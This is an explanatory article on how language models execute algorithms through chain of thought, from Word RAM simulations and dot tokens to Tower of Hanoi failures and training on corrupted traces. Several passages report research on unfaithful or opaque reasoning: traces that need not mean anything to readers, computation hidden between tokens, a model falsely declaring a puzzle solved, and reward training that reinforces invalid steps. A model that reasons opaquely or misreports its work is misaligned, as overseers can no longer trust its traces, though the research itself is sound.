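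Turing machines are also slow, because they have to move along the tape one cell at a time to read a distant cell. An algorithm that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can take about t² on a Turing machine, so a transformer that imitates the machine would need about t² tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, removed most of this overhead by simulating a Word RAM instead. A Word RAM is an idealised computer that can reach any memory cell in one step, the same assumption used for running times in textbooks.

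In their construction, the model records every change to memory in its chain of thought as an address and a value. To read a cell, it looks back for the most recent entry with that cell's address. A program of t steps takes O(t log²(n + t)) tokens, or O(t log(n + t)) if it doesn't multiply or divide. Ignoring constant factors, a program of a million steps would need about 400 million tokens, compared with a trillion if it were simulated through a Turing machine. No method that writes ordinary tokens can do much better, because just writing a number as large as n + t takes about log(n + t) tokens.

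The proof covers three kinds of model, and none is a standard transformer of fixed size. One gets wider as the input gets longer. Another passes both words and vectors of numbers from step to step. The third has an extra recurrent layer, which carries information directly from one token to the next. Whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width can simulate algorithms this efficiently is still an open question.

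Writing out the steps also helps with ordinary problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted competition mathematics problems by how many equations they involved. The open model Qwen-32B got 45.5% of the one-equation problems right when it answered directly, and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With written steps it scored between 82% and 88% however many equations the problems had. If the problems with more equations were also harder in other ways, its scores with written steps should have fallen too.

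### From scratchpads to algorithmic prompting

Experiments showed that written steps help language models before theorems explained why. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write their intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which greatly improved their answers on calculations with many steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt instead, which needed no further training, and called the method chain-of-thought prompting.

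A few examples may not be enough to convey an algorithm. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, illustrate this with 182 + 376. Adding 2 and 6 produces no carry, and adding 8 and 7 produces a carry of 1. A person knows that we carry when a total is above 9, but the example fits other rules just as well, such as always carrying from the second column.

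Their remedy, algorithmic prompting, spells out every operation. The prompt for addition gives an equation for each carry. It also copies the remaining digits into every step, so that the model always works on the last digit and never has to find, say, the seventh from the right. They gave OpenAI's Codex three worked additions with answers of up to five digits, then tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits, at which point the prompt and working filled the text it could take in. They did the same for three other tasks, one of which was to say whether a list of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. These are the results at the longest lengths tested:

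| Task | Length | Algorithmic prompt | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Odd or even | 20 entries | 95.0% | 50.0% |

If errors in different columns were independent, Codex's 90.5% accuracy on 19-digit sums would mean that it got about 99.5% of the columns right. Even a step that reliable would make nearly 10% of the answers wrong when the model has to repeat it 19 times.

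Zhou and Sedghi, two of the researchers, conclude in *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically* (2023) that Codex was executing an algorithm that works on any input. They have better evidence for this than accuracy alone. Whenever Codex got a sum right, all its written steps were right too. When Zhou and colleagues put the same kind of error into every step of the worked examples, accuracy fell to almost zero. A model that was only copying the layout and adding from memory would have kept getting sums right. With errors in only a few steps, accuracy fell slightly, presumably because Codex could still work out the rule from the others.

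Other researchers had found that wrong patterns in ordinary chain-of-thought examples did little harm. A model that improves when it sees such examples may therefore not be following the procedure in them.

When Zhou and colleagues included the detailed addition procedure in prompts for word problems, Codex got worse at identifying what to add. It did better when it could pass each sum to a second copy of the model that had only the addition prompt.

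### Dots in place of steps

The theorems describe what a model could do with written steps, not what a trained model does with them. Extra tokens can also help because each one, whatever it is, gives the model another position at which to compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a model could use these positions when the tokens were meaningless.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained small four-layer transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short strings of digits, the model has to say whether there are three whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, models that first produced a row of dots got 100% right, while models that answered immediately got 66%, which was close to guessing.

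The dots help because 3SUM splits into parts that don't depend on one another's results. Twelve strings make 66 pairs. The model can add up a different pair at each dot's position in one layer, then check in the next layer whether a third string brings the total to zero.

The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included a parallel version of the computation, written out in steps that didn't depend on each other. Half their training examples had dots, and the other half had working that listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. When trained with dots alone, the models stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14, the same as with no dots. When the researchers replaced the list of sums with more natural working, in which later steps depended on earlier results, eight of nine models failed to use the dots, and the ninth appeared to make little use of them.

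Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing on standard tests from dots added before the answer. Some newer models do benefit, without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave large open models problems such as "if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" Adding dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. Inside DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but they were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written down.

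A row of dots widens the computation without deepening it. Since a dot carries no result, the model can't read an intermediate answer back in at the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. A related limit, proved by He and colleagues, holds however a model was trained. If the chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or the question repeated, the model can do no better than a circuit of fixed depth. On long enough sequences of shuffles of five objects, the model can then only guess. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained on such shuffles solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps.

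So for some tasks the model has to do part of the computation in its chain of thought, but the text doesn't have to make sense to a reader. A model could record the ball's position in a private code, or write "cup 2" for cup 5, and do just as well as long as it used the code consistently. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful, and Kambhampati's group has trained models on irrelevant traces without making their answers worse.

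### How much a model can do without writing

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure how long a computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. They break the model's arithmetic into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers gives a count of three, because pairs of numbers can be added at the same time. The opaque serial depth is the smallest such count among all equivalent circuits of reasonable size. Nobody knows how to find that minimum for a real model, so the researchers calculate upper bounds.

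For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Almost all of this comes from the layers, and even at the longest input the largest model accepts, the length of the text adds only 340. These bounds can't be converted into a number of algorithm steps, because a single division in Euclid's algorithm might use much of the depth, and a model may never learn to use most of its depth.

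The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In an ordinary transformer, the depth grows with the number of layers but only logarithmically with the length of the text. With recurrent layers, it can grow in proportion to the length. If a model reasons in vectors that nobody can read, each reasoning step adds the depth of another pass. Li, Svete and colleagues added recurrent layers and vectors to make fixed-width models run algorithms efficiently, so the changes that help a model carry out an algorithm could also make it harder to see which one it is running.

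In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) applied their own version of the measure to models with public weights. The measure mostly followed the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. By design, it ignores most of the training after a model's initial training, so a model can get better at using its layers without changing the measure. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 solved 18% of the equation problems without dots or written steps, and its successor, Kimi K2.5, solved 31%.

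## Giving a model the procedure and checking each step

A model that writes down its steps still has to get each one right. It may get an ordinary problem wrong because it didn't find the right method. Some researchers rule out that explanation by putting the complete procedure in the prompt. The model then only has to follow it, and a program can check every line of the model's output.

### Fifteen models and a list of sums

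Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested models in this way on 55,000 arithmetic problems. Each problem gives two numbers, S1 and S2, and a list of steps like this one:

S3 = S1 + S2

S4 = S3 − S2

S5 = S4 − S2

S6 = S4 − S2

S7 = S2 + S5

If S1 is 8 and S2 is 7, the steps give 15, 8, 1, 1 and 8, so the answer is 8. The lists had 5 to 95 steps. Their "look-back", the number of most recent results a step could draw on, ranged from one to seven. The 15 models all had public weights and ranged from small ones to Kimi K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

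| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63% | 20% |
| Correct prefix | 89% | 28% |
| Wrong answers in which the model gave no readable answer | 29% | 43% |
| First errors that came from losing track of the steps or values | 23% | 36% |

The correct prefix is the fraction of steps a model carried out correctly before its first error. A step counted as correct if it followed from the values the model had already written, so harmless rounding in one step didn't make the next step count as wrong. The figures for the correct prefix and first errors cover the ten models that usually showed their working.

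Some of the fall in accuracy has little to do with following steps. The prompt told the models to show every step and also to output only the final answer, which may have confused some of them. Missing answers explain only part of the fall, since accuracy still dropped from roughly 70% to 30% among responses that contained an answer. Large numbers explain another part, since repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰. Even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% on the shortest lists to 34% on the longest.

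Looking further back also made the task harder. Panda and colleagues found an average drop of about 24 percentage points between a look-back of one and a look-back of seven. Among the ten models that showed their working, the drop was smaller, from 32% to 22%. These models could usually do the sum, but with a look-back of one, about 15% of their first errors came from using the wrong earlier value, and with longer look-backs this rose to between 22% and 26%.

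Many correct answers came with a wrong step. For nine of the ten models, validity among correct answers (the share of correct answers whose written steps were all correct) was between 59% and 71%. Shortcuts could explain this, but there are more mundane explanations. In the example above, nothing uses S6, so a mistake there can't affect the answer. Other steps counted as wrong were small approximations. Raising the tolerance from 0.1% to 1% increased Magistral Small's correct prefix from 52% to 85%.

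Conversely, Mistral 7B first answered 12 to the example above, then worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then gave 12 again. The 12 can't have come from its working.

The largest models did better, but Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each got only about 56% of all the problems right, and gpt-oss-120b got 60%. On a set of easier problems, with small inputs and a look-back of one, Kimi K2.5 got 99% right and almost always wrote a flawless trace. The researchers saved too little of its working on the harder problems to show where it went wrong. They didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

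### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. This falls quickly even when p is high:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 95 steps | 1,023 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 38% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% | 36% | under 0.01% |
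| 99.99% | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9999% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 35% |

A model's accuracy can therefore collapse on long problems even if it is no worse at any single step. Panda and colleagues' results resemble this pattern. With a constant accuracy of p per step, the average correct prefix is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n. Setting p to 96.5% gives a correct prefix of 90% on 5 steps and 28% on 95, close to the 89% and 28% they measured. The models completed more steps before the first error on the long lists, about 27 compared with about 4 on the short ones. The fit is only rough, because the ten models differed a lot and the kinds of errors changed as the lists got longer.

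By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing about 693, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) studied this kind of long execution with an artificial task, in both standard and reasoning models.

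Real errors may not be independent. A model reads its own earlier text, so one mistake could make the next more likely. It could also notice a mistake and correct it, in which case the formula would underestimate its accuracy. Panda and colleagues' models hardly ever corrected a mistake after giving an answer. Counting a later correct answer as a success raised their average accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

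### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard algorithm for n disks moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the other n − 1 on top of it. It moves each smaller stack in the same way. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and eight take 255.

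In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As they approached that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the length limit. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of counters. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

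The paper drew a quick reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen later said it was meant as satire, according to *Bluesky Thread* (2025), but one of its objections was right. In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases, but pointed out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair version takes only 11 crossings.

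Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. Apple dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain failures with eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's revised reply suggests that the models stopped before they had to, and cites one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer short. That may explain some unfinished answers, but not wrong moves. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

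Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This is compatible with Apple's finding, because a model can be better at writing code for an algorithm than at running it, as GPT-4o was with Ford-Fulkerson in Reid and Vempala's tests. The models also seem to have known the puzzle's algorithm already, which may explain why having it in the prompt didn't help them. Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping is less familiar, and that supplying its algorithm made no difference either.

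Compounding errors don't fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 24 successes in 25 attempts, it got about 99.87% of its moves right. At that rate, it should have solved about 71% of the eight-disk puzzles, and most of its errors should have come well after move 40. It also made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100). So its moves became less reliable as the puzzle grew, perhaps because it worked less carefully when it had more to write.

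Even a solved puzzle would not have shown that the model followed the algorithm in the prompt, because Apple's checker accepted any sequence of legal moves that reached the goal. The checker would, however, have caught a failure like the one in *BeyondBench* (2025), where the small model Qwen3-4B tried to solve the puzzle with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. It continued to move 63 and then wrote that all the disks had arrived. Six disks can be solved in 63 moves, but seven need at least 127.

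*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a team in Spain, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests. The Decoder reports that the team largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed the interpretation. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* also warns against choosing a grand explanation for a model's failures over mundane ones. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, otherwise takes Apple's side but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. This doesn't mean that people can't reason, though it might suggest that they shouldn't do long calculations in their heads.

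### What newer models can do

Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system built from language models that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system treated every move as a separate task and threw away responses that showed signs of trouble. For each move, it kept asking the models until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

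Voting works well when errors are independent. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. If an answer has to lead by three votes, the wrong one wins about once in 970,000 moves. With a lead of four, it wins about once in 96 million, which would make a perfect run of a million moves very likely. The result shows that models can apply the rule reliably one move at a time, but not that a single model could do so throughout one long output, because other software split up the work and counted the votes.

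*LEAD* (2026) looks more closely at where long runs fail. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has it write down the position after every move. A checker can then distinguish choosing the wrong move from failing to keep track of the state, where the model chooses the right move but records the resulting position incorrectly.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro did well at Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle similar to one of Apple's, even when the puzzle was disguised. Gemini wrote more as the plans got longer, whereas the models Apple tested had begun to write less. The paper concludes that Gemini works through the blocks one after another, as an algorithm would. The longer output on harder problems supports this, but the paper also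 relies on what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it solved them.

However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and still reports that performance collapses sharply when solutions become too long. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) also found that two frontier models without tools failed on problems with many dependent steps. All the requests had finished normally, so technical failures don't explain this result.

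Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He may well be right, but he gave no figures, and apparently no one has published a rerun of Apple's tests on those models. Subbarao Kambhampati agrees that newer models can follow steps for longer, but he thinks that most of the time they still haven't learned the algorithm.

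Both could be right about the results. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would solve eight disks 97% of the time and appear to have overcome the collapse, but it would almost never solve 16. As of late 2026, then, the collapse at around eight disks is a finding about models from early 2025. It is still unclear whether the newest models have a limit at some larger number of disks, at least when they work without tools.

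### Comparing a model's trace with a computer's

Researchers have to build a checker for puzzles, but they can check a model's trace of a computer program by running the program, recording every variable at every step, and comparing the two traces.

In *GraphStateEval*, Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues did this for three algorithms that explore networks. One of them, breadth-first search, visits the points nearest the start first. Suppose four points have the links A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D. The search starts at A and puts its neighbours, B and C, in a queue. It then visits B, which adds D to the queue, then C, which adds nothing new, and finally D, so the order is A, B, C, D. A model that listed the points alphabetically without using the links would give the same answer, but that method would not produce the contents of the queue, which are B and C after the first visit, C and D after the second,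 and only D after the third.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked one model, Gemma 3 12B, for the full contents of memory at every pass through the algorithm's loop, including the queue or stack and the set of points already visited. They tested it on networks of 3 to 12 points. On simple chains, its traces were almost perfect. On random networks with few links, they got much worse beyond about six points, while on densely linked networks they often stayed accurate up to about ten, because the search there is shallower. In all three algorithms, the model's final answers were right more often than its traces. Kapoor and colleagues call this "algorithmic reward hacking". That is a strong name, since an error in copying the queue could produce the same gap. They also ran each test only once and describe the results as exploratory.

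An exact comparison treats every wrong value alike. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test called CES that separates wrong values from impossible behaviour. A simulation is coherent if it respects the logic of running a program, even when its values are wrong. For example, a model might work out 3 × 4 as 13 and then use the 13 consistently. The simulation is incoherent if the model finds that a loop's entry condition is false and enters the loop anyway. A correct output from an incoherent simulation is suspicious, because the model may have guessed or remembered it.

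Across 16 models and HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, 81% of simulations were coherent, but slightly fewer than half of those (about 38% of all simulations) reached the right output. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, among the strongest models in the study, had the most incoherent simulations. The paper attributes this mainly to shortcuts through natural language, which presumably include guessing what a function returns from its name or description. Both models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a stronger model is more likely to get its answers by following the code.

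CES also compares a model's simulations of the same program on different inputs. A model that really follows the code should do about equally well on inputs that take the same path through it. CES rated this consistency as random in 49% of cases, weak in 45% and strong in the remaining 6% or so. The models also made little use of simulation when finding or fixing bugs, even though tracing the code is an obvious way to find out why it fails.

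### Changing what the symbols mean

A model could produce even a perfect trace of a familiar program partly from memory. One precaution is to change how the program looks without changing what it does. A computer gives the same output if someone renames every variable, and a model that follows the code should too. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced meaningful names such as "maxIter" in their human-written programs with random strings, so that the model couldn't use the names as clues (*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*).

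The opposite precaution is to keep the program as it is and change what its symbols mean. Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models a small language similar to C, together with formal rules for what every symbol does. In one version they swapped pairs of symbols, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". Consider this program:

n = 1; while (n < 5) { n = n + 1; }

Under the usual rules, n goes up to 5. Under the swapped rules, the loop runs only while n is greater than 5, so it never starts, and n stays at 1. A model that recalls what such loops normally do will answer 5, and one that follows the rules in the prompt will answer 1. In another version, the researchers replaced the familiar symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. The program still did the same thing as before, but the model could work out what that was only from the rules.

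The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the usual rules, the best got up to 90% of the final values right. With altered rules and more complex programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the models had to write out long traces and give the rule used at each step, most scored zero and the best reached 35%.

These results show that the models depended heavily on the usual meanings, but not that they ignored the new ones. A person reading + as minus for an hour would also make mistakes, even while remembering the instruction. Wrong answers can help distinguish these cases. In the loop above, an answer of 5 suggests that the model used the old meanings throughout, while some other number suggests that it tried to use the new ones and made a mistake. Errors also compound in long traces. Programs that a language model had translated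 into the small language had a median trace of 180 entries, and a model that got 99% of entries right would write a perfect trace of that length only 16% of the time.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested models without requiring a long output. In their task, PrEx, a model only has to say whether a program will run or stop with an error, and if it stops, which rule it breaks. They took 491 working programs and made five broken versions of each, with faults such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. The second question matters because five in six programs are broken, so a model could score 83% on the first by always predicting an error.

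Swapped symbols change the right answer here too. If / means multiplication and \* means division, then 6 / 0 equals 0, while 6 \* 0 divides by zero and stops the program. PrEx also fixed a possible flaw in the earlier benchmark, where each unfamiliar symbol took several tokens and made the prompts longer. The new symbols take one token each. Even so, the models did especially badly when the meanings changed, and did worse on longer and more complex programs. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what they had learned in training instead of applying the rules. They tested only open-weight coding and reasoning models, so the result may not hold for the best commercial ones.

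### Simulating code and running it

If models can write a correct program but make mistakes when they work through it, the obvious remedy is to let a computer run it. Models with tools do much better on many problems. This could be because writing code helps the model think more precisely, or because the computer is better at carrying out the steps.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it on 40 algorithmic tasks. The model either reasoned in ordinary language, wrote its reasoning as code and simulated the code itself, or wrote code that a computer ran. Simulating the code was only 0.15 percentage points better than reasoning in ordinary language, while running it was 31.6 points better. They also had a second model turn the code back into ordinary language, and the resulting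 reasoning did about as well as the original. So on these tasks, almost all the benefit of tools came from reliable execution.

Tools also help with long problems that models fail to solve on their own. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, when two frontier models could write and run code, their accuracy per step stayed much more stable as problems got longer. We would expect this if errors compound, because a computer makes practically no mistakes at any step, however many there are.

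Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately ruled out tools. They compared a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. The comparison is fair if the question is whether the model can carry out an algorithm itself. For someone who only needs the result, Tong and colleagues' figures are a good reason to let the model write the program and have a computer run it.

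Using a tool also makes the process easier to inspect. When a computer runs the model's program, its record of the steps accurately shows how the program reached its result, while a chain of thought may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. But the computer will run a wrong program as reliably as a right one. If a model's program for the greatest common divisor subtracts once and stops, it will return 9 for 24 and 15 instead of 3. Anyone can still read the program, or test it on those numbers, before relying on it.

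## Training small models on correct, swapped and scrambled traces

Checking a chatbot's steps shows how often they are valid, but not whether valid steps helped the model learn the task. To find out, researchers train small models from scratch on problems whose traces a program can check. They give one model correct traces and another corrupted ones, keep the problems and answers the same, and score answers and traces separately. If the meaning of the steps matters, the model trained on corrupted traces should give worse answers.

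Two studies of this kind, one on mazes and one on school mathematics, got different results, although Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University took part in both.

### Searching a maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model is given the walls, the start and the goal, and has to write a trace of the A\* search algorithm, followed by a path.

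A\* keeps an "open list" of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the steps taken to reach it and an estimate of the steps still needed, and it always explores the cell with the lowest total next. The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. To explore a cell, A\* closes it and puts its free neighbours on the open list. When it closes the goal, it has found a shortest path.

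Suppose the start is (0, 0), the goal is (2, 0), and there is a wall between them at (1, 0), on a grid of three by three. After A\* closes the start, its trace continues:

create 0 1 c1 c3

close 0 1 c1 c3

create 1 1 c2 c2

create 0 2 c2 c4

close 1 1 c2 c2

Each line gives a cell's coordinates, the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps left to the goal. A\* closes (1, 1) before (0, 2) because 2 + 2 is less than 2 + 4. It then goes through (2, 1) to the goal, making a path of four moves in total.

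The researchers' checker replays a trace line by line and reports the first error it finds. There are seven types:

- a line it can't read
- a step into a wall
- a jump to a cell that isn't next to the last one closed
- closing a cell twice
- closing a cell that isn't on the open list
- never closing the goal
- writing a different path from the one the search found

None of these covers exploring cells in the wrong order. A trace that closed (0, 2) before (1, 1) would break the main rule of A\* but apparently still pass, so the check is lenient.

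Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. One learned from "Wilson" mazes, which have narrow corridors and no loops, and another from "Searchformer" mazes, which have randomly scattered walls. After training on correct traces, the Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The Searchformer model solved 56.2% of new Searchformer mazes, and 81.1% of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

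Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes for which the A\* trace was between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, and tested it on shorter and longer searches:

| Length of the A\* trace | Correct paths | Validity among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

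The last row is based on only 81 correct paths, 42 of them with valid traces, but the drop is too large to be chance. Some of the errors may be harmless, because A\* explores many cells that aren't on the final path, and an error in one of those needn't affect the answer.

Another error is harder to explain away. In about 8% of its responses across five kinds of maze, the Wilson model broke no rule in its search but then wrote a different path from the one it had found.

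### Traces from other mazes

To train the "swapped" models, Valmeekam and colleagues kept each maze paired with its correct path but shuffled the traces among the mazes. A swapped model therefore learned to write a search of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path through the maze it was given. The table gives the share of mazes that each model solved. "Drunkard" mazes are open caves carved by a random walk.

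| Training mazes and traces | Same kind of maze | Drunkard mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they matched or beat those trained on correct traces. When the researchers repeated the Searchformer training from a different random starting point, the gap on Drunkard mazes was smaller but still large (87.8% against 66.3%).

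Pfau and colleagues found that extra tokens can help a model even when they are only meaningless dots, but that doesn't explain why irrelevant traces would beat correct ones. Perhaps a model trained on correct traces learns to rely on them, so an error in the search makes the path wrong, while a model trained on swapped traces has to learn to find the path from the maze itself.

The results from mixed training data fit this explanation. Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, but recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A model that relied on its trace would go wrong whenever it wrote an irrelevant one. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help when they are consistent, whether or not they are correct.

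They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others, though the results seem less consistent than that. On Wilson mazes, Qwen solved 99.7% with no trace, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones, so traces had almost no room to improve accuracy. Only correct traces helped on a harder kind of corridor maze, where Qwen solved 78.2% with no trace, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. Every correct path in that last group came with a valid trace. On Drunkard mazes, Qwen did worse with either kind of trace than with none.

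### What a reward for right answers does to the steps

To see what the outcome-based rewards behind reasoning models do to written steps, Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO compares the reward r for each attempt at a problem with the rewards for a whole group of attempts, 16 in this study:

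A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the goal and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely and every token of a failed one less likely, so the "create" and "close" lines get the same credit as the path. If two of the four successes had invalid traces, training would reinforce those traces as strongly as the valid ones. Training favours valid steps only if they lead to right answers more often than invalid steps do.

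The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step. *VeriGate* (2026) explains the trade-off. An outcome reward is reliable and hard to cheat if the program that checks answers is sound, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A process reward does, but its scores usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model being trained can learn to fool.

GRPO raised the Searchformer model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Out of 1,000 mazes, correct paths with a valid trace fell from about 456 to 387, while correct paths with an invalid trace rose from about 106 to 504. The error that grew most was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. Perhaps the model had begun to omit some "create" lines, since this didn't reduce its reward.

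The Wilson model's accuracy rose too, from 79.9% to 89.6%, but its trace validity stayed at 97% to 98%. So outcome-based rewards don't always make traces less valid. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy without writing any valid traces.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies the same problem mathematically and finds that the outcome depends partly on how good the model is before this training starts. If the model is poor, correct early steps may not lead to a right answer often enough for the reward to favour them, and training can settle on something worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the question and the first model's reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that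 reinforcement learning might reward faithful chains of thought, but the chances were "not very high".

A model may also need very little from the traces it learns before reinforcement learning begins. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. They put realistic mistakes into the worked solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through to the end. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

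| Training before GRPO | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Corrupted solutions only (average of many versions) | 13.8% | About 60% |
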